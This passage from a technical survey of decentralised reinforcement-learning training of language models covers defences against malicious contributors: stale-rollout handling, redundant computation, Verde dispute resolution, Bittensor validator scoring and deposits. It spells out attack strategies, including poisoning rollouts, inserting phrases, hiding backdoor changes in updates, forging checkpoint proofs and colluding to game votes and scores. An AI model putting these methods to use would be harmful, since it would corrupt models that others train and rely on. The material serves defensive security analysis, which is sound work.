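|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary asynchronous training | None | 26% | 90% |
| Kardam | Below 1/3 | 29% | 90% |
| Zeno++ | Any | 41% | 82% |
| AFLGuard | Any | 26% | 36% |

AFLGuard did well with a trusted dataset of only 100 examples. Fang and colleagues tested it on the digit dataset MNIST with malicious fractions of up to 45%. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) later introduced Catalyst, which groups similar updates and needs no trusted dataset. *SecureAFL* (2026) presents another defence against poisoning in asynchronous training.

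A trusted gradient is harder to obtain in reinforcement learning. At a success rate of 1% and without a baseline, 16 trusted rollouts usually contain no success, so the trusted gradient v is zero. AFLGuard's limit is then also zero, and the trainer rejects every useful update. Xie and colleagues suggest drawing more samples until v is non-zero, which would take about 100 rollouts on average.

### Matching a rollout to a checkpoint

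If contributors send rollouts, the trainer can check directly whether a rollout is stale. Each rollout comes with the name of the checkpoint that produced it. A validator runs that checkpoint over the text and compares the result with the contributor's TOPLOC proof. If they don't match, the validator can try the other recent checkpoints.

INTELLECT-2 already had most of what is needed to tell stale contributions from malicious ones. Contributors could check a counter for the earliest step that still needed rollouts, and the servers distributing the weights kept only the last five checkpoints. This limit was mainly meant to save disk space, but Jaghouar and colleagues also considered it desirable because the system typically rejected or discarded rollouts from outdated checkpoints. Contributors could be slashed for a rejected file, and the technical report mentions no exception for lateness.

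A trainer could treat late contributors more fairly. Suppose it is at step t, keeps checkpoints t − 4 to t for training, and archives older ones:

| Result of the check | Likely cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Matches t − 3, as labelled | Slow contributor | Use it as a rollout three steps old |
| Matches t − 3, but the label says t | Failed download or false label | Correct the label and record the error |
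| Matches an archived checkpoint outside the window | Very late contributor | Discard it without payment or penalty |
| Matches no checkpoint | Wrong model, corrupted weights or altered text | Reject it and consider a penalty |

Without an archive of old checkpoints, a contributor could label forged text with a deleted checkpoint and claim to be late. A hundred checkpoints of INTELLECT-2's size would take 6.2 terabytes, which a trainer of such models can afford to store. Each check takes up to a hundredth of the compute used for generation, so trying all five recent checkpoints would take up to about 5%. Only mislabelled files would need more than one check.

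A contribution that matches a checkpoint may still contain an inserted phrase, so the validator should also check the token probabilities under that checkpoint. Staleness can explain an unlikely passage only if the older checkpoint would plausibly have generated it. If each token in the phrase has a probability of 0.001 under all five checkpoints, a slow download doesn't explain the phrase.

Neighbouring checkpoints may be too similar to tell apart. INTELLECT-2 used a learning rate of 0.0000003 and eight updates per step. With an optimiser such as Adam, a weight would change by at most about 0.0000024 per step. Contributors loaded the model in bfloat16, a number format in which neighbouring values around 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, so only about one such weight in fifty would change at all. TOPLOC has to tolerate small rounding differences, so it might accept output from either checkpoint. That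 probably matters little for training, because the two checkpoints are almost the same policy, but it is a reason not to penalise a contributor for being one step off.

A rollout can also come from more than one checkpoint. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, study systems that can load new weights while a machine is still generating a completion. The resulting rollout may match no single checkpoint even though the contributor is honest. The trainer can require contributors to finish each rollout with the weights they started with, or it can record the checkpoint for each token and check each part against the checkpoint that produced it.

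Li and colleagues also separate the staleness that builds up during generation from the staleness that builds up while a finished rollout waits. Suppose a machine generates 60% of a completion with checkpoint 10 and the rest with checkpoint 11. It finishes when the trainer is at step 12, and the trainer uses the completion at step 14. The average staleness is 3.6 steps, of which 1.6 come from generation and 2 from waiting. The contributor isn't responsible for time spent in the trainer's queue, so the trainer should measure lateness by when the completion arrived.

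### How much staleness training tolerates

The main INTELLECT-2 run used rollouts that were about two steps old. In an earlier test, rollouts up to four steps old did no harm, but the model had 1.5 billion parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens. The main run used a model about twenty times larger and completions up to sixteen times longer, so the test is limited evidence that the main run could have tolerated four steps. Jaghouar and colleagues call for more research on delays longer than two steps.

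More recent results are mixed. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different limits on staleness and found that higher limits slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of eight steps. *DORA* (2026) found a success rate of 58.9% for fresh rollouts and 55.6% for rollouts one step old. The older completions were longer and came from harder problems, and the gap disappeared when the comparison used problems of equal difficulty. This shows that slightly old rollouts are as likely to be correct, but it doesn't show that training on much older ones is harmless.

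A strict age limit can also remove useful data. A difficult problem may need a long solution, which takes longer to generate and is more likely to miss the deadline. Li and colleagues warn that filtering by age alone can bias training towards short, easy problems.

Other work changes how the trainer uses old rollouts. According to Li and colleagues, the asynchronous training system AReaL limits how far generation can run ahead of training, and M2PO limits extreme importance ratios while keeping most of the useful signal. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that updates with a fixed clipping range become less stable as staleness grows, so it adapts the range to each rollout's staleness. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that when the trainer weights whole rollouts by their importance ratios, old rollouts can produce large ratios and therefore noisier gradients.

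Li and colleagues' method, PACE, discards rollouts only when too many are waiting. It prioritizes discarding those that have waited longest or whose token probabilities have changed most since generation. On six mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 18.7% higher than with unfiltered asynchronous training after the same amount of time. PACE relies on the probabilities recorded during generation, which an attacker in an open run could falsify to make its rollouts look less outdated.

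### What a longer window gives an attacker

A longer window gives attackers more time to choose what to submit. In one INTELLECT-2 experiment, the first file arrived about 10 minutes after the weights did. An attacker who generates ten times as many answers as it submits would need about 100 minutes on the same hardware. That would miss a window of two 22-minute steps (44 minutes) but fit within a window of five (110 minutes). The attack takes the same amount of computation in either case, and an attacker with ten times as many machines could meet the shorter deadline.

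The attacker can also choose among more policies. If training has made an unwanted behaviour rarer, an older checkpoint will produce it more often, and every such rollout will match a valid checkpoint. INTELLECT-2's seed depends on the step, so contributors who can submit work for several steps at once can also choose among several sets of prompts. INTELLECT-2 avoids this with a counter that specifies a single step.

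Attackers can also save up rollouts and release them together. Suppose ten contributors produce rollouts at the same rate, and the three malicious ones hold theirs back for four steps. At the fifth step, each malicious contributor submits five steps' worth of rollouts while the other seven submit one step's worth each, so 68% of the rollouts that arrive are malicious (15 of 22 shares). A cap on how many rollouts the trainer uses from each contributor in a batch would prevent this, and unlike a shorter window, it would not exclude slow machines.

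There is little direct evidence on how these attacks would work in practice. The tests of Kardam, Zeno++ and AFLGuard included attackers, but the models learned from fixed datasets rather than through reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues studied stale rollouts in reinforcement learning, but without attackers.

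## Giving the same task to several contributors

Audits and checkpoint matching need trusted machines that can rerun the model. A trainer with too few of these machines can instead give the same task to r contributors and accept the result that most of them return. Each extra copy takes as much work as the original, and the method works only if honest contributors return the same result, which they normally don't in reinforcement learning.

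### Quorums in volunteer computing

BOINC is the software behind projects such as SETI@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to science. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, counted about 700,000 active devices, all anonymous and untrusted. When a job's results are hard to check directly, the server sends the job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, it sends the job to a third computer, then more if needed, until enough results match (a quorum) or it reaches a limit. Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars, required three matching results in its first year and two since, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013).

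Running every job twice halves the network's capacity. BOINC can avoid most of this loss with adaptive replication. The server counts how many consecutive results from each computer have passed the comparison. Once the count exceeds a threshold, the server duplicates only some of that computer's jobs, and fewer as the count grows. Anderson reports that this keeps errors rare even with malicious volunteers. An adaptive attacker could still work honestly until duplicates become rare and then cheat.

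Some jobs, such as testing whether a number is prime, nearly always have the same answer. A dishonest volunteer can return that answer without computing anything and will usually match the honest volunteers. A trainer who asked contributors only whether an attempt succeeded would have the same problem. If 1% of attempts succeed, a contributor who always reports failure is right 99% of the time. Anderson's remedy is to require extra output from the intermediate steps, which in reinforcement learning means the full rollout.

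### How often colluders win the vote

Suppose 30% of a large pool of contributors collude, and the trainer assigns tasks at random. With three copies, the colluders hold a majority if they receive two or three of them:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

In the running example, the trainer draws from only ten contributors and never gives the same contributor two copies of a task, so the chances are lower.

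| Copies | Majority malicious, large pool | Majority malicious, three of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.183 |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.083 |
| 7 | 0.126 | 0 |

In a large pool, giving each task to three contributors instead of one therefore prevents only slightly more than a quarter of the bad results. Reducing the share of bad results to below 1% takes 31 copies of each task.

Colluders can also avoid exposure by comparing their assignments and lying only on tasks where they hold the majority. They then never lose a vote, so if the trainer evicted contributors who lost votes, it would evict only honest ones.

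Random audits on a trusted machine need far fewer extra runs than giving every task to several contributors. For 1,000 tasks in the running example, running three copies of each adds 2,000 runs and lets through about 183 bad results. Auditing a tenth of the tasks adds at most 100 runs, and the three cheats get about 27 bad results accepted before the trainer has removed them all. Redundancy makes more sense when there is no trusted machine, or when the trainer cannot tolerate even a few bad results and can run enough copies to rule them out.

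### Exact gradients from duplicated work

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applied redundancy to training. The trainer holds the data and has 2f + 1 contributors compute each gradient. In the simpler of its two schemes, contributors work in groups of 2f + 1, and the trainer takes a majority vote in each group and adds up the winning gradients. At most f members of a group are malicious, so the majority result is always the honest one. The trained model is identical to one trained without attackers, however noisy the gradients are, so any convergence proof for attack-free training still applies.

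The paper proves that exact recovery from contributors' messages alone requires at least 2f + 1 copies of each task. The running example needs seven copies, so ten contributors do only as much useful work as 1.4 would without duplication. A hundred contributors, thirty of them malicious, need 61 copies and do the useful work of 1.6. In the 2018 experiments on image networks, DRACO was still sometimes orders of magnitude faster than the geometric median, which can take longer to calculate than the gradients.

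Later methods reduce the number of copies by relaxing one of DRACO's conditions. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) lets the trainer compute a few gradients itself. With f + u copies of each gradient, the trainer has to compute at most f/u gradients, rounded down. For example, ten contributors, up to three of them attackers, can work in two groups of five (f = 3, u = 2), and the trainer then computes the gradient of at most one data point. Each group has at least two honest members, so the trainer can reject any claim that only one member supports. Three attackers can give at most one false claim two or more votes, and the trainer can check that claim by computing one gradient. To find the disputed data point, the trainer asks two disagreeing contributors for the sum of the gradients over half of the data, then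 over half of the disputed half, and so on.

Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019) give up exact recovery in *DETOX*. Small groups of contributors each vote on the result of a shared task, and the trainer applies a robust rule such as the median to the winning results. The number of copies of each task grows only with the logarithm of the number of malicious contributors. With 20 malicious contributors among 1,000, DETOX needs 13 copies and DRACO needs 41. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) point out in *ByzShield* that the DETOX theorems cover malicious fractions only up to 1/40 and assume that attackers are assigned to groups at random. Voting still helps a little when 30% of contributors are malicious. If 70 contributors are split at random into ten groups of seven, attackers win the vote in about one group on average, so about one in ten of the inputs to the median is bad instead of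 three in ten.

ByzShield defends against an attacker who knows the assignments and chooses which contributors to corrupt. Suppose 15 contributors work in five fixed groups of three. An attacker who corrupts two members of a group controls a fifth of the results. ByzShield can instead spread 25 smaller tasks over the same 15 contributors, with three copies of each task, so that any two contributors share at most one task. Three corrupted contributors form only three pairs, so the attacker controls at most three of the 25 tasks, or 12%. In simulations, ByzShield reduced the share of corrupted gradients by 36% on average.

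*Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019) describes a method closer to auditing. The trainer checks for faults only in randomly chosen rounds and assigns more copies of the task only after it finds a fault.

All these methods assume that the trainer supplies the data. In reinforcement learning the data are rollouts, and honest contributors would all compute the same gradient from a poisoned completion, so comparing their gradients would not expose it. Redundancy therefore has to cover the generation of rollouts too.

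### Why honest rollouts differ

Two honest contributors who sample from the same policy almost never write the same text. Even if their next tokens matched 95% of the time, the chance of 500 matches in a row would be less than one in a hundred billion.

Contributors who fix the same random choices can still get different outputs, because rounding can make a sum depend on how its terms are grouped. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, since each sum rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. GPUs split long sums into parts that run in parallel, and different GPUs split them differently. The low-order digits of the token probabilities then differ, which occasionally changes which token the model chooses, and everything after that token may differ too.

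BOINC projects can accept numerical results that agree within a tolerance, but this fails when small differences grow, as they do in generated text. For such jobs, BOINC offers homogeneous redundancy, which sends all copies of a job to computers with equivalent hardware and software. In a small network, this can give attackers a majority. If only four of ten contributors own a certain GPU and three of those four are malicious, at least two of any three copies sent to that group will go to malicious contributors.

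### Shared seeds and reproducible operators

The trainer can specify a random seed for each rollout so that every contributor uses the same random numbers. If their arithmetic is also bit-identical, each task has exactly one correct completion, and comparing two copies is trivial.

The same computation can give different results on identical GPUs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Thinking Machines Lab that repeated runs differ mainly because the server groups requests into batches of varying size, which changes the order of the sums. With operations that don't depend on the batch, an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical output 1,000 times, but generation was much slower. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has since reduced the extra time for rollouts to about 3%. Results also change with the number of GPUs that share a model. *Deterministic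 Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with operations that add numbers in a consistent order.

An open run also needs different types of GPU to produce matching results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a library for this called RepOps (reproducible operators). Each entry in a matrix product is a sum. RepOps computes different entries in parallel but adds the terms of each entry in a fixed order, which leaves part of the GPU idle. The table shows the extra time compared with ordinary PyTorch.

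| Model and GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, A100 | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, T4 (a smaller GPU) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters, A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

These tests used one GPU at a time and 32-bit numbers. Language models usually use 16-bit numbers, which are faster, so the overhead compared with normal rollout generation would probably have been higher.

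Gensyn, the company behind Verde, has since extended the approach. According to its documentation, its Reproducible Execution Environment (REE) runs models of up to 72 billion parameters and can split them across several GPUs. Gensyn also warns that version 0.8.0 does not reproduce some results from earlier versions. A trainer would therefore have to make all contributors use the same version, or an honest contributor who had not updated could appear to be cheating.

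### Comparing success rates

Contributors who sample freely should still have similar success rates on the same prompt. The trainer can compare these rates without special software, but the comparison requires many rollouts.

Suppose one contributor succeeds 30% of the time and another 40%. A standard test needs about 356 rollouts from each to detect the difference 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the trainer already knows that the normal rate is 30%, the test needs about 172 rollouts from the contributor in question. A false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which is more suitable if a failed test leads to a penalty, raises the requirement for comparing two contributors from 356 rollouts each to about 775.

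A GRPO group of 16 is much too small for this comparison, because two honest contributors' success rates would typically differ by about 17 percentage points by chance alone. The trainer can pool results over many prompts if the contributors answered the same ones. In horizontal sharing they always do, so the comparison requires no extra completions.

An attacker can keep its success rate normal, so the trainer should compare other statistics too. In the earlier example of an attacker promoting a programming library, half of the submitted answers used the library, compared with 10% of honest answers. Only about one in 16,000 honest groups of 16 would contain eight or more such answers. But it is hard to know which features to count, and a trainer who tracks thousands of them will see many rare coincidences. An attacker can also spread its selection over more groups to make each group less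 unusual.

### Settling a dispute with Verde

Majority voting fails when colluders outnumber honest contributors on a task. Refereed delegation needs only one honest contributor per task. If two contributors return different results, a referee finds the exact operation where they diverged and recomputes only that. Arun and colleagues adapted this older idea to machine learning in Verde, which works as follows for a training job:

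1. Both contributors start from the same model, data and random seed, and run the job with RepOps. Each sends a hash of its final result, a short fingerprint that changes if the result does. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
2. Otherwise, each contributor sends hashes of its saved checkpoints, and the referee finds the first pair that differ. Both contributors rerun the stretch before that checkpoint and save more often. They repeat this until they have isolated a single training step.
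3. Each contributor lists every operation in that step, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The list must match the hash that the contributor has already sent, so nobody can change their story. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
4. If the contributors name different operations, the referee checks the model's definition. If they name different inputs, it checks which input matches the records they agree on. If only the outputs differ, it recomputes the operation.

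With 20 checkpoints per round, three rounds are enough to find one step among 8,000, and each contributor reruns less than 6% of the job. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computation and data transfer that a full step requires. For rollouts, the steps are the model's passes for successive tokens, so the procedure finds the first disputed token and then the operation that caused the dispute.

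If colluders receive every copy of a task, they can agree on a false result and no dispute begins. When 30% of a large pool is malicious and each task has three copies, colluders receive all three with probability 0.027 and at least two with probability 0.216. In the running example, the probability that they receive every copy is 0.008 with three copies and zero with four.

The main drawback is having to run the task twice. With RepOps, running the 8-billion-parameter model twice on an A100 takes about four times as much computing as running it once normally. That is more than an audit takes, but cryptographic proofs of correct execution take at least 10,000 times as much computing as the program itself. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes variants that need less computing. For inference, the second contributor can check finished text in a single pass. For training,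 it can rerun one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints, backed by a penalty much larger than the payment for the job.

### Use in practice, and what agreement cannot show

Gensyn has deployed Verde and RepOps in Judge, a system in which a language model evaluates answers. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a prediction market in which models from RL Swarm, the company's open reinforcement learning network, bet on the answers to reasoning problems. In this market, Verde checks Judge's decisions, not the rollouts that trained the models. Gensyn has since archived RL Swarm, and its documentation lists no official swarms as running. INTELLECT-2 used audits, not votes between contributors. Redundant rollout generation therefore has much less of a track record than redundancy in volunteer computing.

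Tasks that use outside tools are harder to duplicate. A web search may return different results an hour later, so contributors can reproduce such a rollout only if someone records the tool's outputs and replays them. The contributor who makes the recording could falsify it, and every honest rerun would then agree with the false version.

Even perfect agreement shows only that the model produces this text from this prompt and seed. Gensyn's *Introducing REE* makes a similar point about the receipt that REE issues with each result, which another party can verify by rerunning the job. A contributor who is allowed to choose the seed can therefore submit only the answers they prefer, and every honest rerun will reproduce those answers.

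If the trainer chooses the seed, the contributor can only withhold a completion it dislikes, for example by pretending that its machine failed. An honest contributor with the same task would still return it.

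## Stake, validator scores and slashing

A contributor that discards a completion and blames a machine failure loses nothing unless missing work costs it money. Some networks therefore base payments, bans or the loss of deposits on the results of their checks. Penalties can make up for checks that catch only a fraction of bad work, if contributors want to be paid and whoever scores them is honest.

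### From rollout to payment in grail-v0

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a reinforcement learning network that paid outsiders for rollouts. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that issues tokens to more than a hundred projects, called subnets. Contributors (called miners) generated rollouts, validators checked and scored them, and a central trainer updated the model.

The network worked in windows of about six minutes. In one window, a contributor downloaded the latest checkpoint, answered its assigned prompts and uploaded the rollouts with proofs. In the next, validators took a small sample and checked that:

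1. the file had the right format and used the model's vocabulary;
2. the prompt was the assigned one, and the reported reward matched the validator's own calculation;
3. the hidden-state proof matched the assigned checkpoint;
4. the reported token probabilities matched that checkpoint, and their distribution was typical of the model;
5. the completion had reached the maximum length or stopped at a plausible place.

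Recalculating the reward catches the kind of false report that INTELLECT-2's bounds check would miss, at least in the sampled rollouts.

The trainer chose contributors with a good record and trained on their new rollouts before validators had finished checking them. Templar Research argues that a trusted contributor who cheats can affect only one window, which contained about three updates in the main run. But a contributor who failed the proof was banned for only about two hours, or 20 windows. If the trainer trusted the contributor again as soon as the ban ended, the contributor could poison one window in 21, and three colluders taking turns could poison one in seven.

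### The checkpoint proof and two cheats

The proof resembles TOPLOC. At each token that the validator challenges, the contributor takes the 32 largest hidden-state values and converts each to a whole number between −15 and 15 on a logarithmic scale. It multiplies each number by a random coefficient between −127 and 127 and reports the sum. With three values instead of 32, the numbers 12, −9 and 7 and the coefficients 50, −20 and 30 give

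600 + 180 + 210 = 990

If rounding on the validator's GPU turns the 7 into an 8, the validator gets 1,020. The difference of 30 is within the tolerance, which starts at 50 and grows for later tokens.

Templar Research puts the chance of guessing all 16 challenged sums at one in 2¹⁴⁸. This calculation treats every possible sum as equally likely, but sums of random products cluster around zero. If the coefficients are uniformly random, a contributor who always answered zero would be right at least 1.3% of the time, within the calculation's tolerance of 100. The chance of passing all 16 is then roughly one in 2¹⁰⁰, which is still negligible.

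Some cheats generated the text with a smaller model, then ran the assigned model over it to obtain genuine hidden states. Others altered the first few tokens of a completion to reveal the answer, so the model no longer had to reason and the completions became much shorter. Both methods exploited the fact that the proof doesn't show which model generated the text, a gap Prime Intellect acknowledged in TOPLOC.

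The developers then added the distribution check. The validator calculates the probability that the assigned model gives to each token and mainly uses the 10th percentile of these probabilities, both over the whole completion and near its start. Using a smaller model lowers the percentile for the whole completion, and altering the opening lowers it near the start. A short phrase inserted in the middle of a long completion would barely change the 10th percentile, so the completion would probably still pass.

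Honest rollouts sometimes fail the distribution check too, so validators banned a contributor only if a significant share of its sampled rollouts failed. Suppose 5% of honest rollouts fail, and a validator samples 16 per window and bans at five failures. An honest contributor then has a 0.09% chance of a ban in each window, or about one ban every five days. A contributor who cheats on one rollout in ten, and whose cheated rollouts always fail, has only a 7% chance of a ban in each window.

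### Training results and pay

In the main run, the network trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems for 100 windows, or about ten hours. The share of training problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from about 3% to 41%. Part of this gain may come from better formatting, because an instruction-tuned model that starts at 3% probably gives many answers in the wrong format. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 57.9% with four worked examples in the prompt to 72.2% with none. A conventional run with fresh rollouts at every step gave similar results, but Templar Research cautions that it compared only one run of each kind.

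One A100 GPU running the standard software produced about 128 rollouts per window, while the top contributor produced more than 7,000. Pay was proportional to the fourth power of a contributor's share of valid rollouts, which encouraged high output. A contributor with 55 times the output of another earned about nine million times as much.

The fourth power discourages false identities. A contributor that splits its output equally between two accounts receives an eighth of its former score in total, since 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. But the same rule rewards colluders who merge their accounts. If the ten contributors of the running example produce equal numbers of rollouts through separate accounts, the three malicious ones together earn 30% of the pay. If those three submit everything through one account, their score is 3⁴ = 81, compared with a total of 7 for the seven honest contributors, and they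 earn 92%. The scores also determined which contributors the trainer trusted, so the rule could increase a large attacker's influence on the model.

The trainer had three to four times as many rollouts as it could use. It ranked groups by how much their rewards varied and by reward per token, and kept the highest-ranked. An attacker who selects among genuine outputs can exploit this ranking by filling each group with a mix of short correct answers and wrong ones.

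### Combining validators' scores

Validators can cheat as well, for example by giving high scores to contributors they own. Bittensor combines their scores with a rule called Yuma consensus. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the contributors, and its voting power is proportional to its stake, the tokens that it or its backers have deposited. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the chain finds the highest score for each contributor that validators with at least half of the stake gave or exceeded, and lowers any higher score to that level.

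Suppose three validators score two contributors, X and Y, and validator C secretly owns Y.

| Validator | Stake | Score for X | Score for Y | X after clipping | Y after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 35% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

For X, only A, with 40% of the stake, supports a score of 0.9. A and B together hold 75% and support 0.8, so the limit is 0.8. For Y, only C supports a score of 1, but B and C together hold 60% and support 0.2, so the limit is 0.2.

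Contributors are paid in proportion to their clipped scores, weighted by stake:

X: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.60

Y: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.16

Y gets 0.16/0.76 = 21% of the contributors' pay. It would get 36% without clipping and 15% if only A and B voted. Most of the gain that remains after clipping comes from C's score of zero for X, because clipping lowers high scores but doesn't raise low ones.

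Disagreement also costs C money. Half of the tokens go to validators, in proportion to stake times clipped scores once the scores have been stable for a while. C has 25% of the stake but gets 6.6% of the validators' pay. If C had scored X at 0.85 and Y at 0.15 instead of lying, it and its contributor would together have received about 20% of all the tokens rather than 14%. Bittensor calls this penalty slashing, but the formulas reduce only the validator's claim on future rewards, not its deposit.

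The limit for each contributor is a stake-weighted median, so its breakdown point is half of the stake, however many validators there are. If C had 60% of the stake, A 25% and B 15%, the limit would be 0 for X and 1 for Y, and Y would receive all of the contributors' pay even though two of the three validators were honest. If instead A held 60% and the other two were malicious, they could raise Y's share only from 10% to 16%.

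That threshold applies to a single round. Over many rounds, pay becomes new stake, so a minority's share can grow. Bittensor simulated networks in which honest validators' scores varied by 40% of the average score. Scores on the real network typically vary by 20% to 40%. In the simulations, an attacker that held 40% of the stake and did 30% of the useful work could eventually gain a majority. An honest majority of stake is therefore safe in the long run only if honest contributors also do most of the useful work, about 70% in this example.

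### Concentrated stake and copied scores

A few large holders can gain control of half of the stake more easily than they can gain control of half of the validators. Gaspar (2026), in *State of Bittensor*, reports that about half of all Bittensor tokens were staked in a general pool in May 2026 and 21% were staked directly in subnets. The exchange Kraken was the second-largest validator in the general pool. In many subnets, the top 20 to 50 holders owned most of the circulating tokens. Gaspar, a strategist at a trading firm, discloses a financial interest in the network.

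Rewarding agreement also gives validators a reason to copy each other's scores. A validator who publishes the same scores as the majority is never clipped and earns its full reward without checking any rollouts. If B copies A in the example above, their joint 75% of the stake looks like a broad majority, but only A is checking rollouts, so a mistake by A or a bribe to A would determine everyone's pay.

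One defence against score copying is to hide the scores. TAO Times' *Cheaters Begone!* reports the launch of a commit-reveal system, apparently in December 2024. The system encrypts scores until a later date, so copiers can use only old ones. This should work well if contributors' performance changes quickly, but badly if the same contributors lead for weeks, because old scores are then still nearly right.

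Another way to discourage validators from copying scores is to reward those who recognize good contributors early, since copiers can only follow scores that others have already given. Bittensor's *Consensus-based Weights* describes an option called liquid alpha, which helps validators who discover a good contributor build up a claim on its rewards quickly. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a newer version of Yuma that also rewards early recognition. A validator who scores a good contributor highly before the others do may be clipped at first, so the extra reward has to outweigh that loss.

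### Scoring an update by its effect

Templar, an earlier network from the same team, asked contributors for model updates instead of rollouts. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, tests what an update does to the model. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, explain, the validator takes a random sample of training text, applies a small multiple β of the update Δ to the model θ, and measures how far the loss L falls:

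score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Raw scores fluctuated a lot between rounds, but rankings within a round were more reliable. The validators therefore ranked five contributors per round and fed the ranks into a rating system designed for multiplayer games.

The validator assigned each contributor its own data to catch those who copied somebody else's update. An honest update should lower the loss more on its assigned data than on random data, whereas a copied one should do equally well on both. The validator also checked that updates arrived on time, had the right format and came from a nearly current model. Each failure multiplied part of the contributor's score by 0.75, so eight in a row cut that part by 90%. The network then scaled the updates from the 15 top-scoring contributors to equal length and averaged them.

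Lidin and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model this way for 20,000 rounds, with no control over who joined. The model scored within half a percentage point of a centrally trained model on three benchmarks. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a later run that also used Gauntlet, to train a 72-billion-parameter model. Both runs were pre-training on fixed text, not reinforcement learning.

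Gauntlet can detect attacks that defeat Krum and the median, because it measures how much an update reduces the loss, whereas they compare updates with one another. For small steps, the fall in loss is proportional to the inner product of the update and the true gradient. The table compares the two approaches on the earlier million-parameter example, in which the true gradient has length 0.1.

| Update | Distance from the true gradient | Inner product with the true gradient | Distance-based rule | Loss test |
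|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest update | 1 | 0.010 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Small shift that reverses the step | 0.18 | −0.008 | Accepts | Rejects |
| True gradient plus a hidden change of length 0.5 at right angles to it | 0.5 | 0.010 | Accepts | Accepts |

The honest inner products vary by only about 0.0001. If the validator's own sample were as noisy as one contributor's update, its measurements would vary by about 0.001, and it could still easily separate the first two rows. The advantage comes from trusted data, as in Zeno++ and AFLGuard, and it doesn't require an honest majority of contributors.

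A loss test misses the hidden change in the last row. That change might plant a backdoor that affects only unusual inputs, like the one in Baruch and colleagues' digit experiment. A validator that measured only reward would likewise pay in full for Blagoev and colleagues' poisoned completions.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a contributor could send one very large update before its score falls. Scaling all updates to equal length limits the risk from a large update. After averaging, the network also keeps only the sign of each entry, so every parameter moves by the same small amount. If we ignore the compression step, one attacker among 15 could still choose the signs of up to 0.5% of the parameters by concentrating its whole update on them, even if the other 14 contributors all disagreed.

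Applying Gauntlet to reinforcement learning would take a lot of computation. A validator can measure loss on the same text before and after an update, which removes much of the noise, but measuring reward takes fresh rollouts. Suppose one contributor's update raises the success rate from 30% to 30.1%. Detecting that difference 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would take about 3.3 million rollouts from each version of the model. A validator would do better to check the rollouts themselves.

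### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a contributor gains g from every bad submission that is accepted, and the validator catches each one with probability p and confiscates a deposit D. The expected profit is (1 − p)g − pD, so cheating doesn't pay if

D > g(1 − p)/p

The deposit must exceed 9g at p = 10%, 19g at p = 5% and 99g at p = 1%. The factor (1 − p)/p is also the average number of bad submissions that get through before the first detection, so the deposit must exceed the total the cheat can expect to gain before being caught.

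A ban can replace the deposit if the contributor expects to earn enough from honest work. Suppose it makes a profit of h per window honestly and can gain an extra g by cheating once per window. A ban of 20 windows costs it 20h, which deters cheating if g is below about 1.05h at p = 5%, or about 0.2h at p = 1%. Competition tends to reduce h. In TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, a promotional summary from February 2026, the Templar team says that token prices and hardware costs left contributors little room to optimise. A ban costs a contributor little if it was barely making a profit, and even less if it can open a new account.

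False alarms make deposits more expensive. If the validator also rejects honest submissions with probability q, honest contributors sometimes lose their deposits too. Cheating is then worse than honest work only if

D > g(1 − p)/(p − q)

For p = 5%:

| Honest submissions rejected | Deposit needed | Average loss per honest submission |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19g | 0 |
| 1% | 24g | 0.24g |
| 3% | 48g | 1.4g |
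| 4% | 95g | 3.8g |

The trainer must raise pay by the amount in the last column, or honest contributors will leave. If q reaches p, no deposit works. It therefore makes sense to penalise only failures that honest machines almost never produce, such as a mismatched hidden-state proof, and to leave doubtful work unpaid. INTELLECT-2's rules did not distinguish between such failures and doubtful work.

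An attacker who wants to corrupt the model weighs the deposit against the value of the damage, which may be unrelated to g. With a deposit of 19g and p = 5%, the attacker gets 19 bad submissions accepted, on average, for each deposit it loses, so each accepted submission costs it g. If g is one dollar, 10,000 poisoned submissions cost about $10,000, minus whatever the network pays for them. A deposit just large enough to stop people from cheating for money therefore makes sabotage cheap. A larger deposit makes sabotage more expensive but also keeps out honest contributors without much capital.

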